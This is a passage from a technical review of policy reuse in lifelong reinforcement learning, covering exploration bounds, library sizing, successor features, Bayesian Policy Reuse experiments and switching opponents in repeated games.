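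With 20 types and a 5% failure probability, ln(C/δ) is about 6, so the phase takes about 600 tasks if p_min is 1% and about 6,000 if it is 0.1%. Doubling the number of types to 40 adds only about 70 tasks at a p_min of 1%. Rarity matters far more here than it did for the delayed switch, because an agent needs ten times as many tasks to encounter a type that is ten times rarer.

The formula is fairly accurate when many types are rare. If one type makes up 81% of tasks and the other 19 make up 1% each, the agent needs about 590 tasks for a 95% chance of encountering every type. If only one type is that rare, about 300 tasks are enough. In Brunskill and Li's simulation, with three equally likely grid worlds, the formula gives 13 tasks, and the chance of missing a world in that many tasks is about 1.5%. Their agent did worse than an earlier Bayesian method during those 13 tasks but earned significantly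 more reward over all 150.

Brunskill and Li's theory requires only one encounter with each task type because it also assumes that every task lasts long enough for the agent to try each action in each state many times. When tasks are short, the agent has to encounter a type repeatedly before it has a decent policy and model for it. If a type makes up 1% of tasks, a 95% chance of at least three encounters requires about 630 tasks, and the same chance of at least thirty requires nearly 4,000.

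Brunskill and Li acknowledge that their assumption "essentially ignores extremely rare MDPs". Whether this is harmless depends on how many rare task types there are. After n tasks, a type with probability p is still missing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected share of later tasks that belong to this type and have no entry is p(1 − p)ⁿ. That share never exceeds about 1/(2.7n), because a type that is likely to be missing is also rare among later tasks. With 20 types, at most about 1.2% of later tasks are therefore uncovered on average after 600 tasks, whatever the types' frequencies.

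Coverage is much lower when there is a long tail of rare types. If there are 10,000 types with a probability of 0.01% each, the agent has seen at most 600 of them after 600 tasks, so at least 94% of the tasks in deployment will be of a type it has never seen. By the formula, it would need about 122,000 tasks to see them all. Since the agent can't rely on having seen every type, it needs policies that work on many types at once.

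### When a type turns up late

The formula also assumes that the offline phase draws tasks with the same probabilities as deployment. If the offline phase has zero probability of drawing a task type that occurs in deployment, extending it will not cover that type.

*The Online Coupon-Collector Problem and Its Application to Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Brunskill and Li, 2015) drops this assumption along with p_min. The agent doesn't know how many types exist, and an adversary may choose their order. On each task, the agent can either explore fully, which reveals whether the type is new, or assume the type is known and reuse what it has learned. Exploring a known type wastes effort. Treating a new type as known causes a larger loss, and in the model the agent doesn't discover the mistake.

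Their solution is never to stop exploring altogether. The agent explores task number t with probability 1/√t, which is 10% for the 100th task and 1% for the 10,000th. Over T tasks, it loses return in two ways:

- It explores about 2√T tasks, most of them needlessly.
- It mishandles a new type until it happens to explore a task of that type. The chance of exploring never falls below 1/√T, so on average this takes at most √T meetings per type.

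Both losses grow with the square root of the number of tasks, T, so the loss per task shrinks towards zero whatever order the types arrive in. Brunskill and Li prove that no method can improve on this growth in the worst case, even when the tasks come at random. The hard case is a type that makes up about 1/√T of all tasks. An agent that never finds this type mishandles about √T tasks, but finding it takes about √T explorations.

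This guarantee applies to the total loss and does little to ensure that the agent discovers a rare type in the short run. The agent needs more than 22,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of discovering a type that makes up 1% of tasks, compared with 300 if it explored every task.

Brunskill and Li allow the agent to explore only when a task looks odd, as a practical way to reduce exploration, but show that this doesn't help in the worst case. An agent that mistakes a new type of task for a known one follows a policy suited to the known type, and may never reach the states where the two types differ. This is the same problem as the greedy agent's lock-in, except that here the true type isn't on the agent's list.

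Their grid-world simulation includes such a case. Three task types each have one corner that gives a reward 75% of the time. The fourth type also has such a corner, which one of the known policies leads to, but its opposite corner gives a reward 99% of the time. An adversary withheld the fourth type until the agent with a fixed opening phase had finished exploring, then presented it for 25 tasks in a row. That agent noticed the new type only when it reached the better corner by chance. The agent that kept exploring found the corner and then collected more reward.

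Continued exploration can also help when nobody manipulates the order of tasks. In a simulated painting job, a robot worked with four types of human partner, one of which made up 7% of tasks and the others 31% each. For a 5% failure probability, the 2013 formula gives an opening phase of 63 of the 80 tasks in the series. The agent with this fixed phase averaged a reward of 18,543 per task, while the agent that gradually explored less averaged 18,801. The first agent was slightly ahead after its opening phase, at 19,428 against 19,012, but only 17 tasks remained. A long offline phase is worthwhile only if deployment is also long, or if mistakes before deployment do little harm, as in a simulator.

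### Good results now, missing data later

Many agents have to perform well even on their early tasks. A health app, for example, has to help its first users too. *The Fallacy of Minimizing Cumulative Regret in the Sequential Task Setting* (Xu, Zhang and Murphy, 2024) proves that an agent that does as well as possible on one task may end up with too little data for the next.

They consider two tasks. In the first, the agent makes T decisions and learns as it goes. Its *cumulative regret* is the total reward it loses compared with the best policy. It must then choose a single policy for the second task using only the data from the first, and the *simple regret* is how much reward that policy loses per decision compared with the best one. For example, the app's designers might reward healthy behaviour at first and later decide to reward keeping users responsive as well. The app has recorded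 both outcomes from the start, but only for the messages it sent.

The core of the proof needs just two options. In the first task, option 1 pays 0.5 and option 2 pays 0.4, so a good learner soon avoids option 2. In the second task, option 1 again pays 0.5, while option 2 pays either slightly more or slightly less than that. Only data on option 2 can show which is the case. If the agent tries it N times, it loses 0.1 × N in the first task and can detect a difference of roughly 1/√N in the second. A hundred tries cost 10 and leave a possible error of about 0.1. Cutting the error to 0.01 takes 10,000 tries, which cost 1,000. In general,

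simple regret × √(cumulative regret) ≥ a constant.

When the difference is about 1/√N, the two cases produce such similar data that any method has a substantial probability of picking the wrong option.

If the second task is the same as the first, minimizing cumulative regret hardly conflicts with minimizing simple regret. Cumulative regret can grow as √T while simple regret shrinks as 1/√T, and both rates are the best possible. If the task changes, an agent that holds its cumulative regret to √T may have a simple regret of about 1/T^(1/4). Ignoring constants, that is 0.1 after 10,000 decisions, compared with 0.01 under pure exploration.

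Xu and colleagues also calculate how much extra exploration is worthwhile, which depends on the length of the second task. If the second task has 1,000 decisions, again ignoring constants, the agent should explore at random throughout a first task of fewer than about 100 decisions. If the first task also has 1,000 decisions, about 10% of its choices should be random. Beyond about 10,000, they advise no extra exploration. But their supporting bound covers only exploration rates of at least about 1/√T, so keeping a few random choices seems safer. In their simulations, a standard bandit algorithm kept improving on the first task while its simple regret on the second stayed flat. With 10% random choices, the simple regret went to zero, but the average loss on the first task did not.

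These results concern one-step decisions and a second policy that can't learn from its own mistakes. An agent that picks from a library and observes the results can correct some errors, so it would probably be affected less. But a frozen library has much the same limitation as the second policy, because its contents depend entirely on what the agent did earlier.

Another theorem in the paper covers longer series of tasks, in which the available options change between tasks and a small neural network describes the rewards. An algorithm that favours options which might still turn out well can face a series, exponentially long in the network's width, in which it loses at least a fixed amount on every task. This loss persists however long each task lasts, so extra time on each task can't replace variety among tasks.

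### Which policies to keep

An agent that has faced hundreds of tasks could store a policy for each, but it would then spend most of a new task trying them out. Mahmud and colleagues tried to find the right number of policies to keep. Their method clusters similar old tasks and keeps one policy per cluster.

They measure how similar two tasks are by swapping their optimal policies. The distance between tasks i and j is the return lost in the swap, in whichever direction the loss is greater:

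d(i, j) = max{ V_i(π_i) − V_i(π_j), V_j(π_j) − V_j(π_i) },

where V_i(π_j) is the return on task i of the policy that is optimal for task j. Suppose the baker's fan-oven routine makes the loaf one point worse in a gas oven, and her gas-oven routine makes it four points worse in a fan oven. The distance is then four. If two ovens work in entirely different ways but call for the same routine, the distance is zero. This is looser than the definition of a task type in *Bayesian Policy Reuse*, which requires every stored policy to do about equally well on both tasks.

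The tasks whose policies the agent keeps form an *ε-net*, which means that every old task lies within a distance ε of one of them. A coarse net gives a small library that is quick to search. A fine one leaves smaller gaps but takes longer to search. To weigh the two, Mahmud and colleagues need to know what searching costs, and they derive this from a selection rule they call EXP-3-Transfer. It works as follows:

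1. The agent has c + 1 options, namely c stored policies and Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the new task from scratch. All start with equal weight.
2. In each episode it picks an option at random, mostly in proportion to the weights, but with a small extra chance for every option.
3. It runs the option for the whole episode and divides the return by the probability with which it picked that option. This makes up for the fact that it sees the results of some options less often than others.
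4. It raises the option's weight exponentially with the adjusted return.
5. At intervals, it drops any stored policy whose average return is clearly below that of another stored policy. It never drops Q-learning, which may still improve.

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1. Over T episodes, the agent's average return then falls short of the best stored policy's by at most

2.63 × √((c + 1) ln(c + 1) ÷ T).

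Halving this limit takes four times as many episodes because of the square root. With four stored policies, one for each of the robot golfer's clubs in the comparison, the limit first drops below 1 at the 56th episode and is uninformative before then. The golfer managed with three shots because its models let it learn about all four clubs from one shot. EXP-3-Transfer has no such models and must try every policy separately. But it also needs no prior, so past frequencies can't bias its choice among the stored policies.

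Q-learning is included to limit negative transfer. If no stored policy suits the new task, the weights should shift towards Q-learning. This protection is weaker than it looks, because the analysis treats the reward Q-learning would get in each episode as fixed in advance. Q-learning improves with practice, so an agent that runs it in only a tenth of the episodes may get less from it than an agent that runs it in every episode. Performance in practice also depends on dropping bad policies early. Without that step, Mahmud and colleagues' method could not outperform the older method of Fernández and Veloso.

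To choose a library, they add the search limit to the average gap that the net leaves on old tasks. The table applies their formula to an invented example, in which larger libraries leave smaller average gaps:

| Stored policies | Average gap on old tasks | Total for 1,000 episodes | Total for 10,000 episodes | Total for 100,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
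| 30 | 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0 | 1.80 | 0.57 | 0.18 |

The best number of policies to keep rises from 3 to 10 to 30 as the task gets longer. Keeping all 100 is never best here, although it leaves no gap on the old tasks. These totals are upper limits on the loss, so a real agent may do well with more policies than the formula gives.

Because the gap is averaged over the old tasks, the frequency of each task type matters again. Suppose two of 100 old tasks are one-offs that need quite different policies, so that swapping their policies loses 0.6. Merging the two raises the average gap by only 0.012, because they make up 2% of the collection. Going from ten policies to nine lowers the search limit by 0.028 if the new task lasts 1,000 episodes. The formula therefore favours the merger, and the agent loses up to 0.6 whenever one of those tasks returns. Mahmud and colleagues also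 tried a version that uses the worst case instead of the average, but found that it treated clearly different tasks as similar. They chose the average, so a rare type can lose its policy before the agent forms a prior.

For a new task, Mahmud and colleagues add a term to their bound that grows with the largest difference between the new task's rewards and dynamics and those of an old task. Even a small difference can make the bound useless. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, a reward difference of 0.025 in a single state makes the term as large as the highest possible return. The bound also compares the agent with the old policies, so it doesn't limit the library gap on the new task.

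Fernández and Veloso build their library one task at a time. Their agent learns each new task with the help of old policies, then compares the average reward from episodes guided by the most useful old policy with the average reward from the new policy. It stores the new policy only if the first average is less than a fraction δ of the second. They call the stored policies *core policies*. On an office floor with 15 rooms, the agent learned 50 tasks with different goal locations. With δ at 0.25, it kept about 14 policies, roughly one per room. With δ at 0 it kept only the first policy it learned, and with δ at 1 it kept almost every policy. Keeping only about 14 policies did not hurt performance. Average reward rose above 0.2 for every δ from 0.25 up, compared with about 0.16 for a single stored policy and 0.12 for learning from scratch.

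This rule does not depend on how often a task occurs. A one-off task that needs a new policy gets one immediately, and the fiftieth fan oven adds no policy. But coverage here depends on the agent being able to keep learning. A policy for one corner of a room brings the agent into the right room, and the agent then learns the last few steps to its goal. An agent that could only select policies would walk to the wrong corner and usually earn no reward. Two goals in the same room may be far apart by Mahmud and colleagues' swapping distance, so an agent that only selects would probably need a library of many more than 14 policies.

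### Covering rewards the agent has never met

The 50 office tasks differ only in their rewards, since the walls and the robot's movements stay the same. In this situation, one method can cover tasks the agent has never met, however rare, but it requires every task's reward to be a weighted sum of the same measurable features.

Take a delivery robot whose reward depends on two features, parcels delivered and battery saved. Each task gives them different weights, which are never negative and add up to one. For every stored policy, the robot records the expected discounted total of each feature, known as the policy's *successor features*. Suppose it has these three policies:

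| Policy | Parcels delivered | Battery saved |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 |
| Balanced | 7 | 7 |
| Careful | 0 | 10 |

The robot can now calculate each policy's return on a new task by multiplication, without running any of the policies. If parcels have a weight of 0.8 and battery 0.2, the fast policy earns 8, the balanced one 7 and the careful one 2.

The agent can also combine its stored policies instead of following just one. In each state, it can calculate the return from taking each action and then following each stored policy, and take the action with the highest return. This is called *generalised policy improvement*. Barreto and colleagues proved in 2017 that the combined policy does at least as well on the new task as every policy in the library, so library regret is zero or negative. Their theorem does not establish how far the combined policy is from the optimum.

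*Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) closes this gap with a *convex coverage set*, a library that contains an optimal policy for every choice of weights. Suppose the three policies above form such a set. A fourth policy that delivers 4.5 parcels and saves 8 units of battery isn't needed because, for any weights, at least one of the three earns more, even though none of them beats it on both features. With a complete set, generalised policy improvement is optimal for every reward of this form.

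To build the set, Alegre and colleagues choose which tasks to practise instead of training on tasks as they arrive. The robot starts with the extreme weights and learns the fast and the careful policy. With only these two, its best choice switches from one to the other where the weights are equal, and both earn 5 there. A known theorem guarantees that the library falls furthest short of the optimum at one of these switching points, so the robot trains there next and finds the balanced policy, which earns 7. The switching points are now at parcel weights of 0.3 and 0.7. If training at both finds nothing better, the set is complete, and the robot has covered infinitely many tasks with five training runs. The choice of training tasks did not depend on how often each task occurs. An offline phase of this kind is long enough once training at any switching point would bring no improvement.

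Even when the set of learned policies is incomplete, the shortfall on a new task is guaranteed to grow at most in proportion to the distance between that task's weights and the nearest weights the agent has practised. With a discount factor of 0.95 and feature vectors of length at most 1, the shortfall at a distance of 0.05 is at most 2 out of a possible 20.

In a simulation where a submarine trades the value of treasure against time, combining three learned policies reproduced every policy in the complete set. A simulated robot arm with four targets needed five training rounds, and choosing practice tasks at random took longer. A rival method, which always trains on the task where the library's return is lowest, stopped too early. A low return may mean only that no policy can do much better on that task, while the library may fall furthest short of the best possible return on a task where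 its own return is already fair.

The guarantee holds only under three conditions. First, the agent must know the new task's weights. The robot golfer would not know them, because it cannot measure the distance to the hole. Second, the reward must be a weighted sum of the chosen features, with no negative weights. Third, the dynamics must stay the same, because Alegre and colleagues define all their tasks with a single set of transition probabilities.

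The method depends on the dynamics staying the same. If the delivery robot moves to a building with wet floors, its balanced policy might deliver three parcels instead of seven. The stored totals are then wrong, so the robot may rank its policies wrongly and the guarantee no longer holds. A baker could use successor features to handle guests who care more about crust or speed, but not to handle an unfamiliar oven. For new dynamics, she again needs experience with enough ovens, and the rarest type again determines the length of the offline phase.

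### Working from records alone

An agent may have no chance to practise before a new task, as in LEVER, a system by Vitenko and colleagues. Its tasks again differ only in their rewards. Each of four basic goals, such as reaching an exit or collecting gold, has its own policies, and a new task adds several of these goals together.

LEVER's basic method adds up the values that the stored policies assign to each action. This explains its trouble with longer planning. The value of a step towards the gold is calculated as if the agent will go on collecting gold, and the value of a step towards the exit as if it will leave, so adding them gives the agent credit for doing both. Successor features avoid this error by estimating what a single policy would earn under the whole new reward, but the agent must have recorded the total of every feature for every policy.

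Missing records are the other obstacle, because in the basic method LEVER can use a step only if all the policies in the combination have recorded it. Adding a policy for another goal may therefore shrink the set of usable steps. If every policy had recorded 80% of the possible steps, independently of the others, three policies would share about half of them and five about a third. A library that covers each goal well can still fail on the combination.

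Keeping the three most promising policies for each goal captured most of the achievable return, whereas trying every combination often took longer than training a new policy. Vitenko and colleagues also stored a good, a middling and a weak version of each policy, mainly to train the model that ranks the candidates. The weaker versions may also provide records of steps that a new task requires. A good policy's records can lack these steps because it keeps to the states that yield high return on its own task.

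## Simulations of policy libraries without an opponent

In a simulation, the experimenter knows which task the agent faces and can work out which stored policy suits that task best, so simulations can measure losses that theorems only bound. In some experiments, the agent has a good policy for every task, and experimenters measure how long it takes to find the right one. In others, they remove policies and measure how much return the agent loses without them. Experimenters draw the tasks at random or fix them in advance, so no opponent picks tasks to exploit the agent's habits.

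### How quickly an agent finds the right policy

Rosman and colleagues simulate a bank's telephone service that has to adjust to the way each caller speaks. It has 20 speech models, each treated as a policy, and one of them fits each caller best. The models lie on a scale, so a neighbour of the best one fits 95% as well, and one ten steps away fits half as well. When the service fails to deal with a request, the caller becomes frustrated, then annoyed, then angry, and may hang up at any point. The reward is 10 for a completed call and −3 for a failed one.

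In 1,000 simulated calls, the agent chose a policy by sampling from its belief, which it updated using one of three signals: the caller's successive moods, the rewards during the call, or only the return. Regret eventually reached zero with all three, but it was lowest with the moods and highest with the return. This order is expected, because a return that shows only success or failure carries at most one bit of information. Identifying one of 20 equally likely models takes log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits, so an agent that sees only returns can't reliably identify the right model in fewer than five calls. A real service may have only the return to use, since a caller's frustration is hard to measure.

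The larger experiment is a version of the poaching problem. The reserve is a grid of 26 by 26 cells with 68 locations where a poacher may hide, and the agent, a drone, has a policy for surveying each one. The poacher stays in one place for the whole task and does not try to evade the drone. A flight to the right location gives a signal of about 200. The signal drops by 20 for each cell of distance and disappears beyond three cells. From a hilltop, the signal drops by 30 per cell but reaches 15 cells, so one flight there can reveal the poacher's approximate distance across much of the reserve.

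Rosman and colleagues tried six selection rules on ten random tasks. Sampling from the belief, the knowledge gradient and a rule that favours flights likely to reduce uncertainty all settled after about 15 flights, compared with 68 for trying every location in turn. Expected improvement settled fastest. Two rules had not settled after 50 flights. One was the greedy rule with 30% random choices, which would waste almost three flights in ten even if the poacher's location were known. The other picks the policy most likely to reach a chosen target return, and its results depend heavily on that target.

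Ten tasks are too few to rank the rules that settled. After five flights, the sampling rule's regret had a standard deviation of 103 across tasks, so its average is uncertain by about 33 either way.

On another 50 random tasks, Rosman and colleagues compared Bayesian Policy Reuse, using expected improvement, with two general-purpose methods. UCB1, a bandit algorithm that favours options with a high average or few tries, was slower because each flight gave it information about only one policy. GP-UCB also learns about similar policies, but it needs a measure of similarity, which they had to approximate from the old tasks. So that UCB1 would not have to try all 68 locations first, they gave it each policy's average return over all tasks. When every location is equally likely, most of those averages are much alike and give little indication of where to look. Bayesian Policy Reuse had models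 of the signals for all 4,624 (68 × 68) combinations of policy and task. The comparison therefore mainly shows how valuable those models are, and is weaker evidence about which selection rule is better.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on policies trained with deep reinforcement learning, in five simulated control problems with two to four stored policies each. They first gave the agent ten episodes on new tasks close to the old ones. Then, on tasks far from all the old ones, they compared an agent limited to its library with one that could learn a new policy. The table gives the average return over the ten episodes for close tasks and the final return for distant ones. Higher is better, and returns are comparable only within a row.

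| Simulated problem | Close tasks, return as signal | Close tasks, transitions as signal | Distant tasks, library only | Distant tasks, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving to a goal on a plane | −193 | −55 | −895 | −40 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 95 | 98 | 34 | 96 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 224 | 260 | −33 | −25 |
| Four-legged walker | −96 | −57 | −288 | −70 |
| Humanoid walker | 1,109 | 1,197 | 344 | 1,348 |

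On close tasks, single transitions were a better signal than returns in all five problems. Part of the advantage comes from letting the agent update its belief after every step and switch policies mid-episode, whereas the original method has to finish the episode with whatever policy it picked. In the first two problems, the agent did almost as well in its first episode as the best stored policy. The robot golfer couldn't benefit this way because it can't change clubs during a swing.

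The advantage also depends on good models. With 50,000 recorded transitions per old task, the four-legged walker averaged −57. With 1,000, about ten full-length episodes, it averaged −231, much worse than the −96 it got from returns alone. The spacecraft and the pole showed the same reversal when the agent had only 100 transitions per task. A rare task type leaves few records, so a rich signal could make the agent worse at recognising it. But these experiments reduced the records for all old tasks equally, so they don't show what happens when one poorly modelled type competes with several well-modelled ones.

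### When the right policy is missing

To test smaller libraries, Rosman and colleagues took a random subset of the 68 surveillance tasks as the library and drew the new task from all 68. They did this 200 times for each combination of library size and number of flights. Regret was lower with larger libraries and with more flights. A designer who knows how long a task will last could use such results to decide how large a library to build.

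A random subset covers this reserve fairly well because a nearby location can substitute for the right one. If every location has three close neighbours, a library with half of the locations lacks the right one and all three neighbours in only about 6% of cases, and a library with a quarter of the locations does so in about 31%. A library built from uneven past experience could do worse, since it would tend to lack whole areas where poachers seldom went.

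It is unclear which loss this experiment measures. Library regret doesn't count the loss from policies missing from the library, so a smaller library should lower it because there is less to search, but regret rose. Either the comparison was with the best of all 68 policies, or the agent's belief was misleading when its models didn't cover the task.

The library gap is clearer in Liu and colleagues' distant tasks. On the plane, the four stored policies lead towards the corners, while the new goals lie between them, seven to nine units from the nearest stored goal. The reward at each step is roughly minus the distance to the goal, so an agent that picked the nearest stored goal and waited there would lose about 800 over 100 steps. The actual loss was 895, which means most of it came from the library gap rather than from poor selection. With a new policy, the agent lost only 40.

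Learning a new policy barely helped with the spacecraft, where the return rose from −33 to −25. It helped a great deal in the other four problems, but these final returns leave out what the agent lost while learning. The agent also has to detect that it needs a new policy. It starts learning one when its average return over several episodes stays below a threshold, which the designer has to set in advance. The belief can't be used to detect this need because it only compares the known tasks with one another.

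### How many policies a set of tasks needs

Tasks that look different may need the same behaviour. Mahmud and colleagues built 100 tasks by pairing each of ten corridors that could contain the goal with each of ten strengths of wind that pushes the agent off course. Their clustering method grouped all tasks with the same goal, regardless of wind strength, so ten policies were enough. When the tasks arrived one at a time, the method produced 12 main clusters.

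Their own surveillance experiment is harder. The grid has 64 locations in 16 groups of four, and a task requires the agent to check up to four locations in the right order. A correct check gives a reward of 200, a check elsewhere in the right group gives 190, and any other check gives -10. Tasks with three locations have 16³ = 4,096 possible sequences of groups. A library from 300 old tasks can cover at most 7% of these, so its usefulness depends heavily on whether new tasks resemble old ones.

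Mahmud and colleagues compared EXP-3-Transfer, which chooses among stored policies and Q-learning, with the older method of Fernández and Veloso, giving the agent up to 10,000 episodes per task. The older method did better when past tasks were few and simple, but EXP-3-Transfer overtook it as their number and difficulty grew, and its lead was especially large at 300 past tasks. EXP-3-Transfer also obtained much more reward than Q-learning alone, so there was no sign of negative transfer.

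Clustering the old tasks raised the total reward of EXP-3-Transfer but lowered that of Fernández and Veloso's older method. Mahmud and colleagues suggest that this is because Fernández and Veloso's agent explores with old policies, so even a policy that doesn't solve the new task may lead it somewhere useful. A small library helps an agent find one good policy quickly, but it may lack the variety that would help an agent that is still learning.

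Task length also mattered, as the formula for library size implies. The version designed for 1,000 episodes did best over the first 1,000, but the versions designed for 5,000 and 10,000 episodes later overtook it.

They also tested a simpler clustering method, which starts a cluster from an arbitrary task and adds every task within a set distance. On the original grid, it often did as well as their own search. They then changed the grid so that only one location in each group could stand in for the others. With 200 old tasks, the simpler method earned 3.8 million over 10,000 episodes, against 8.4 million for their search. These totals can't be right as printed, because two checks per episode worth 200 each allow at most 4 million, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

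Bossens and Sobey (2022), in *Lifetime Policy Reuse and the Importance of Task Capacity*, measure directly how many policies a set of tasks needs. *Task capacity* is the number of tasks divided by the smallest number of policies that together do nearly as well as possible on all of them. If 27 tasks need nine policies, the capacity is three. The agent always knows which task it faces. It keeps training a fixed number of policies on tasks that come up in random order and equally often.

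Their 27 tasks involve balancing a pole on a cart, with three values each for the mass of the cart, the mass of the pole and its length. The highest possible score is 200. They tested two learning algorithms, DQN, which learns the value of each action, and PPO, which changes its policy in small steps. The table shows average scores when each task has a fixed policy:

| Policies | DQN, whole run | DQN, end of run | PPO, whole run | PPO, end of run |
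|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 25 | 68 | 58 |
| 2 | 119 | 56 | 78 | 64 |
| 4 | 156 | 123 | 80 | 77 |
| 9 | 162 | 176 | 81 | 84 |
| 14 | 156 | 180 | 76 | 91 |
| 27 | 148 | 180 | 69 | 85 |

Bossens and Sobey consider a policy library large enough if its score over the whole run is at least 95% of the score with one policy per task. By that standard, DQN needs four policies and PPO only one. But with four policies, DQN ended at 123 instead of 180, because training on some tasks erased what it had learned on others. At the end of the run, nine is the smallest number of policies tested that meets the 95% standard for either algorithm. This is close to the rough estimate of eight that Bossens and Sobey made beforehand from how the poles fell under random actions.

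The number of policies needed grows with the variety of tasks, but adding tasks between existing ones makes little difference. Using five values for each property instead of three gave 125 tasks over the same range. On these tasks, DQN averaged 155 with four policies and 158 with nine, but only 128 with 27, probably because each policy got less training.

Their other 18 tasks are much less alike. In a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the agent has to touch an object in half the tasks and avoid it in the rest, and the object looks the same in both cases. Using a version of DQN with memory, one policy earned an average reward of 0.016 per step, nine policies earned 0.220 and 18 earned 0.309. Bossens and Sobey report a capacity of two tasks per policy, which means nine policies for the 18 tasks. But nine policies earned 29% less than 18 policies did, so by their 95% standard each task needs its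 own policy.

When the library is too small, it helps to choose well which tasks share a policy. With two policies in the maze game, an agent that could choose between them for each task earned 0.098, twice what it earned with a random fixed assignment. With nine policies, the choice no longer helped.

### The missing test of frequency bias

None of these experiments tests an agent whose prior favours some tasks on the tasks it doesn't favour. Rosman and colleagues draw their tasks at random, and where they state a prior it is uniform. Liu and colleagues also start from a uniform belief, and for the close tasks they choose three new tasks near each old one. EXP-3-Transfer has no prior. Therefore none of the experiments, including their own, tests the bias that Rosman and colleagues admit in their footnote.

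A proper test of the bias in these experiments would make some tasks rare, select those tasks deliberately, and report their regret separately. With random sampling, a type that makes up 5% of tasks would be absent from a sample of ten 60% of the time. A sample of 50 would contain two or three on average, too few to have much effect on the overall result. In the surveillance grid, for example, the agent could have a prior that strongly favours three of the hills while the poacher hides near the fourth. The bias might be small there, because a hilltop flight gives so much information. It would probably be larger in the telephone service if the agent saw only returns.

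The closest evidence on rare tasks is about forgetting. In the maze game, Bossens and Sobey compared how well the agent did on a task before and after it had worked on others. DQN with a memory lost little or no performance when the task came back almost at once, but a lot after 30 or more blocks of other tasks. A rare task comes back after longer gaps, so an agent that keeps training a shared policy would probably forget it more. Freezing the library avoids this, but then the agent can't improve a policy that was poor when it was frozen.

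Patil and Ghofrani propose a benchmark that keeps the new tasks fixed and varies how much the old ones overlap with them. This would measure the effect of coverage. To measure frequency bias, the benchmark would also have to keep the set of old tasks fixed and vary how often the agent encounters each one.

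## Games against opponents and the benign environment assumption

In a game, unlike in the simulations so far, the opponent gains when the agent chooses badly. Researchers have adapted Bayesian Policy Reuse to games several times, and each version drops part of the footnote's assumption that the environment is "benign". Rosman and colleagues never define "benign", which can mean at least four things.

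### Four meanings of "benign"

Each meaning protects a different step of the method:

| What "benign" could mean | Step it protects | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task types turn up as often as they did in the past | The prior | The agent starts with the wrong odds and takes longer to find the right policy |
| The task does not change without notice | The belief update | Old evidence about a task that has ended outweighs new evidence |
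| Nobody picks tasks or fakes signals to exploit the agent | The choice of policy and the observation model | An opponent picks the task that the agent handles worst, or misleads it about which task it faces |
| The agent can recover from a wrong trial | Trying policies out and averaging regret over trials | One bad trial ruins all the later ones |

An environment can be benign in the sense that nobody is working against the policy, yet still change in ways that make the policy perform worse. If a drought moves the animals to other waterholes, poachers will turn up in new places, although nobody is trying to fool the drone. According to the theory of priors, the loss in performance from such a shift depends on its size and on the length of the task. A museum visitor who grows tired halfway through also changes the display's task without any ill intent.

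The poaching problem, which Rosman and colleagues call adversarial, could violate all four conditions. Poachers can change their preferred locations between seasons, move during a search, and avoid the places the drone searches first, and the death of a rhinoceros is irreversible. The paper's simulation leaves all of this out, so its figure of about 15 flights holds only for a poacher who ignores the drone.

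### A poacher who can predict the search

Suppose the drone has 15 flights to search the 68 locations, and each flight reveals only whether the poacher is at the location it visits. (In the full simulation, signals from neighbouring locations also help.) If the drone always searches in the same order, a poacher who knows the order can hide in one of the last 53 locations, where the drone never finds him. If it picks 15 different locations at random, it finds him 15/68, or about 22%, of the time, wherever he hides. No search can guarantee a better chance, because a poacher who hides at random has the same 22% chance of being at one of the 15 locations, whichever ones the drone visits.

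A poacher who can also move between flights gains little. The drone can pick a location at random from all 68 for each flight, and it then finds him with probability 1 − (67/68)¹⁵, or 20%. Being predictable lowers the drone's chance of finding him far more than his movement does.

Most selection rules in Bayesian Policy Reuse are predictable. Expected improvement, the knowledge gradient and purely greedy choice each always pick the same policy for a given belief, so a poacher who knows the drone's prior and models can work out where it will go first. Sampling from the belief is random, and with a uniform prior it amounts to the random search above. But if the prior puts 95% of its probability on 15 usual hiding places, each of the other 53 has only a 0.1% chance of getting the first flight, so this frequency bias lets the poacher hide safely in any of them.

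The poacher could also fake the signal. A decoy that produces the signal the drone would get at his real location makes the drone almost certain that it has found him. One accurate reading at the decoy's location would correct the mistake, but if the decoy keeps working, the drone would stay there for the rest of the task.

### Opponents that switch between fixed strategies

In *Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents*, Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues (2016) drop the assumption that the task stays the same. In their method, BPR+, a task is an opponent's strategy, and the library holds the best response to each known strategy. The opponent plays one fixed strategy for a while, then switches to another without notice.

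Their test game is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets nothing. The opponent has three strategies:

- Bully always defects, and the best response is to defect as well.
- Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the agent's last move, and the best response is to cooperate.
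- Pavlov cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise, and the best response is to play Pavlov too.

The original method can react slowly to a switch because its belief becomes too certain. Suppose every round against tit-for-tat triples the odds against Bully. After 50 rounds, the odds are 3⁵⁰ to one. If the opponent then switches to Bully, it takes another 50 rounds of equally strong evidence to bring the odds back to even. BPR+ keeps every belief above a small minimum. With a minimum of 1%, the odds stop at about 100 to one, and five rounds are enough to reverse them. In the experiments, BPR+ detected a switch from tit-for-tat to Bully within three rounds. An older method, which explores at random until a stored model fits perfectly, needed more than 30 rounds to reach the best reward again.

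A minimum belief doesn't help if the opponent's behavior looks the same after the switch. Against Bully, the agent defects in every round. If the opponent switches to tit-for-tat, it copies those defections and so behaves just like Bully. The agent keeps earning 1 per round when it could earn 3. This is the same lock-in as the greedy agent's, and the remedy is also to try something else occasionally. BPR+ does this more often when recent rewards are low, which Hernandez-Leal and colleagues call *drift exploration*. Cooperating once loses the agent a point, but a tit-for-tat opponent will cooperate in the next round, which Bully never does.

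The table shows average rewards per round when the opponent switches halfway through 100 rounds. The perfect agent knows about the switch at once.

| Switch | Perfect agent | BPR+ with drift exploration | BPR+ without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bully to tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 1.67 | 0.99 |
| Bully to Pavlov | 2.00 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| Tit-for-tat to Bully | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.95 |
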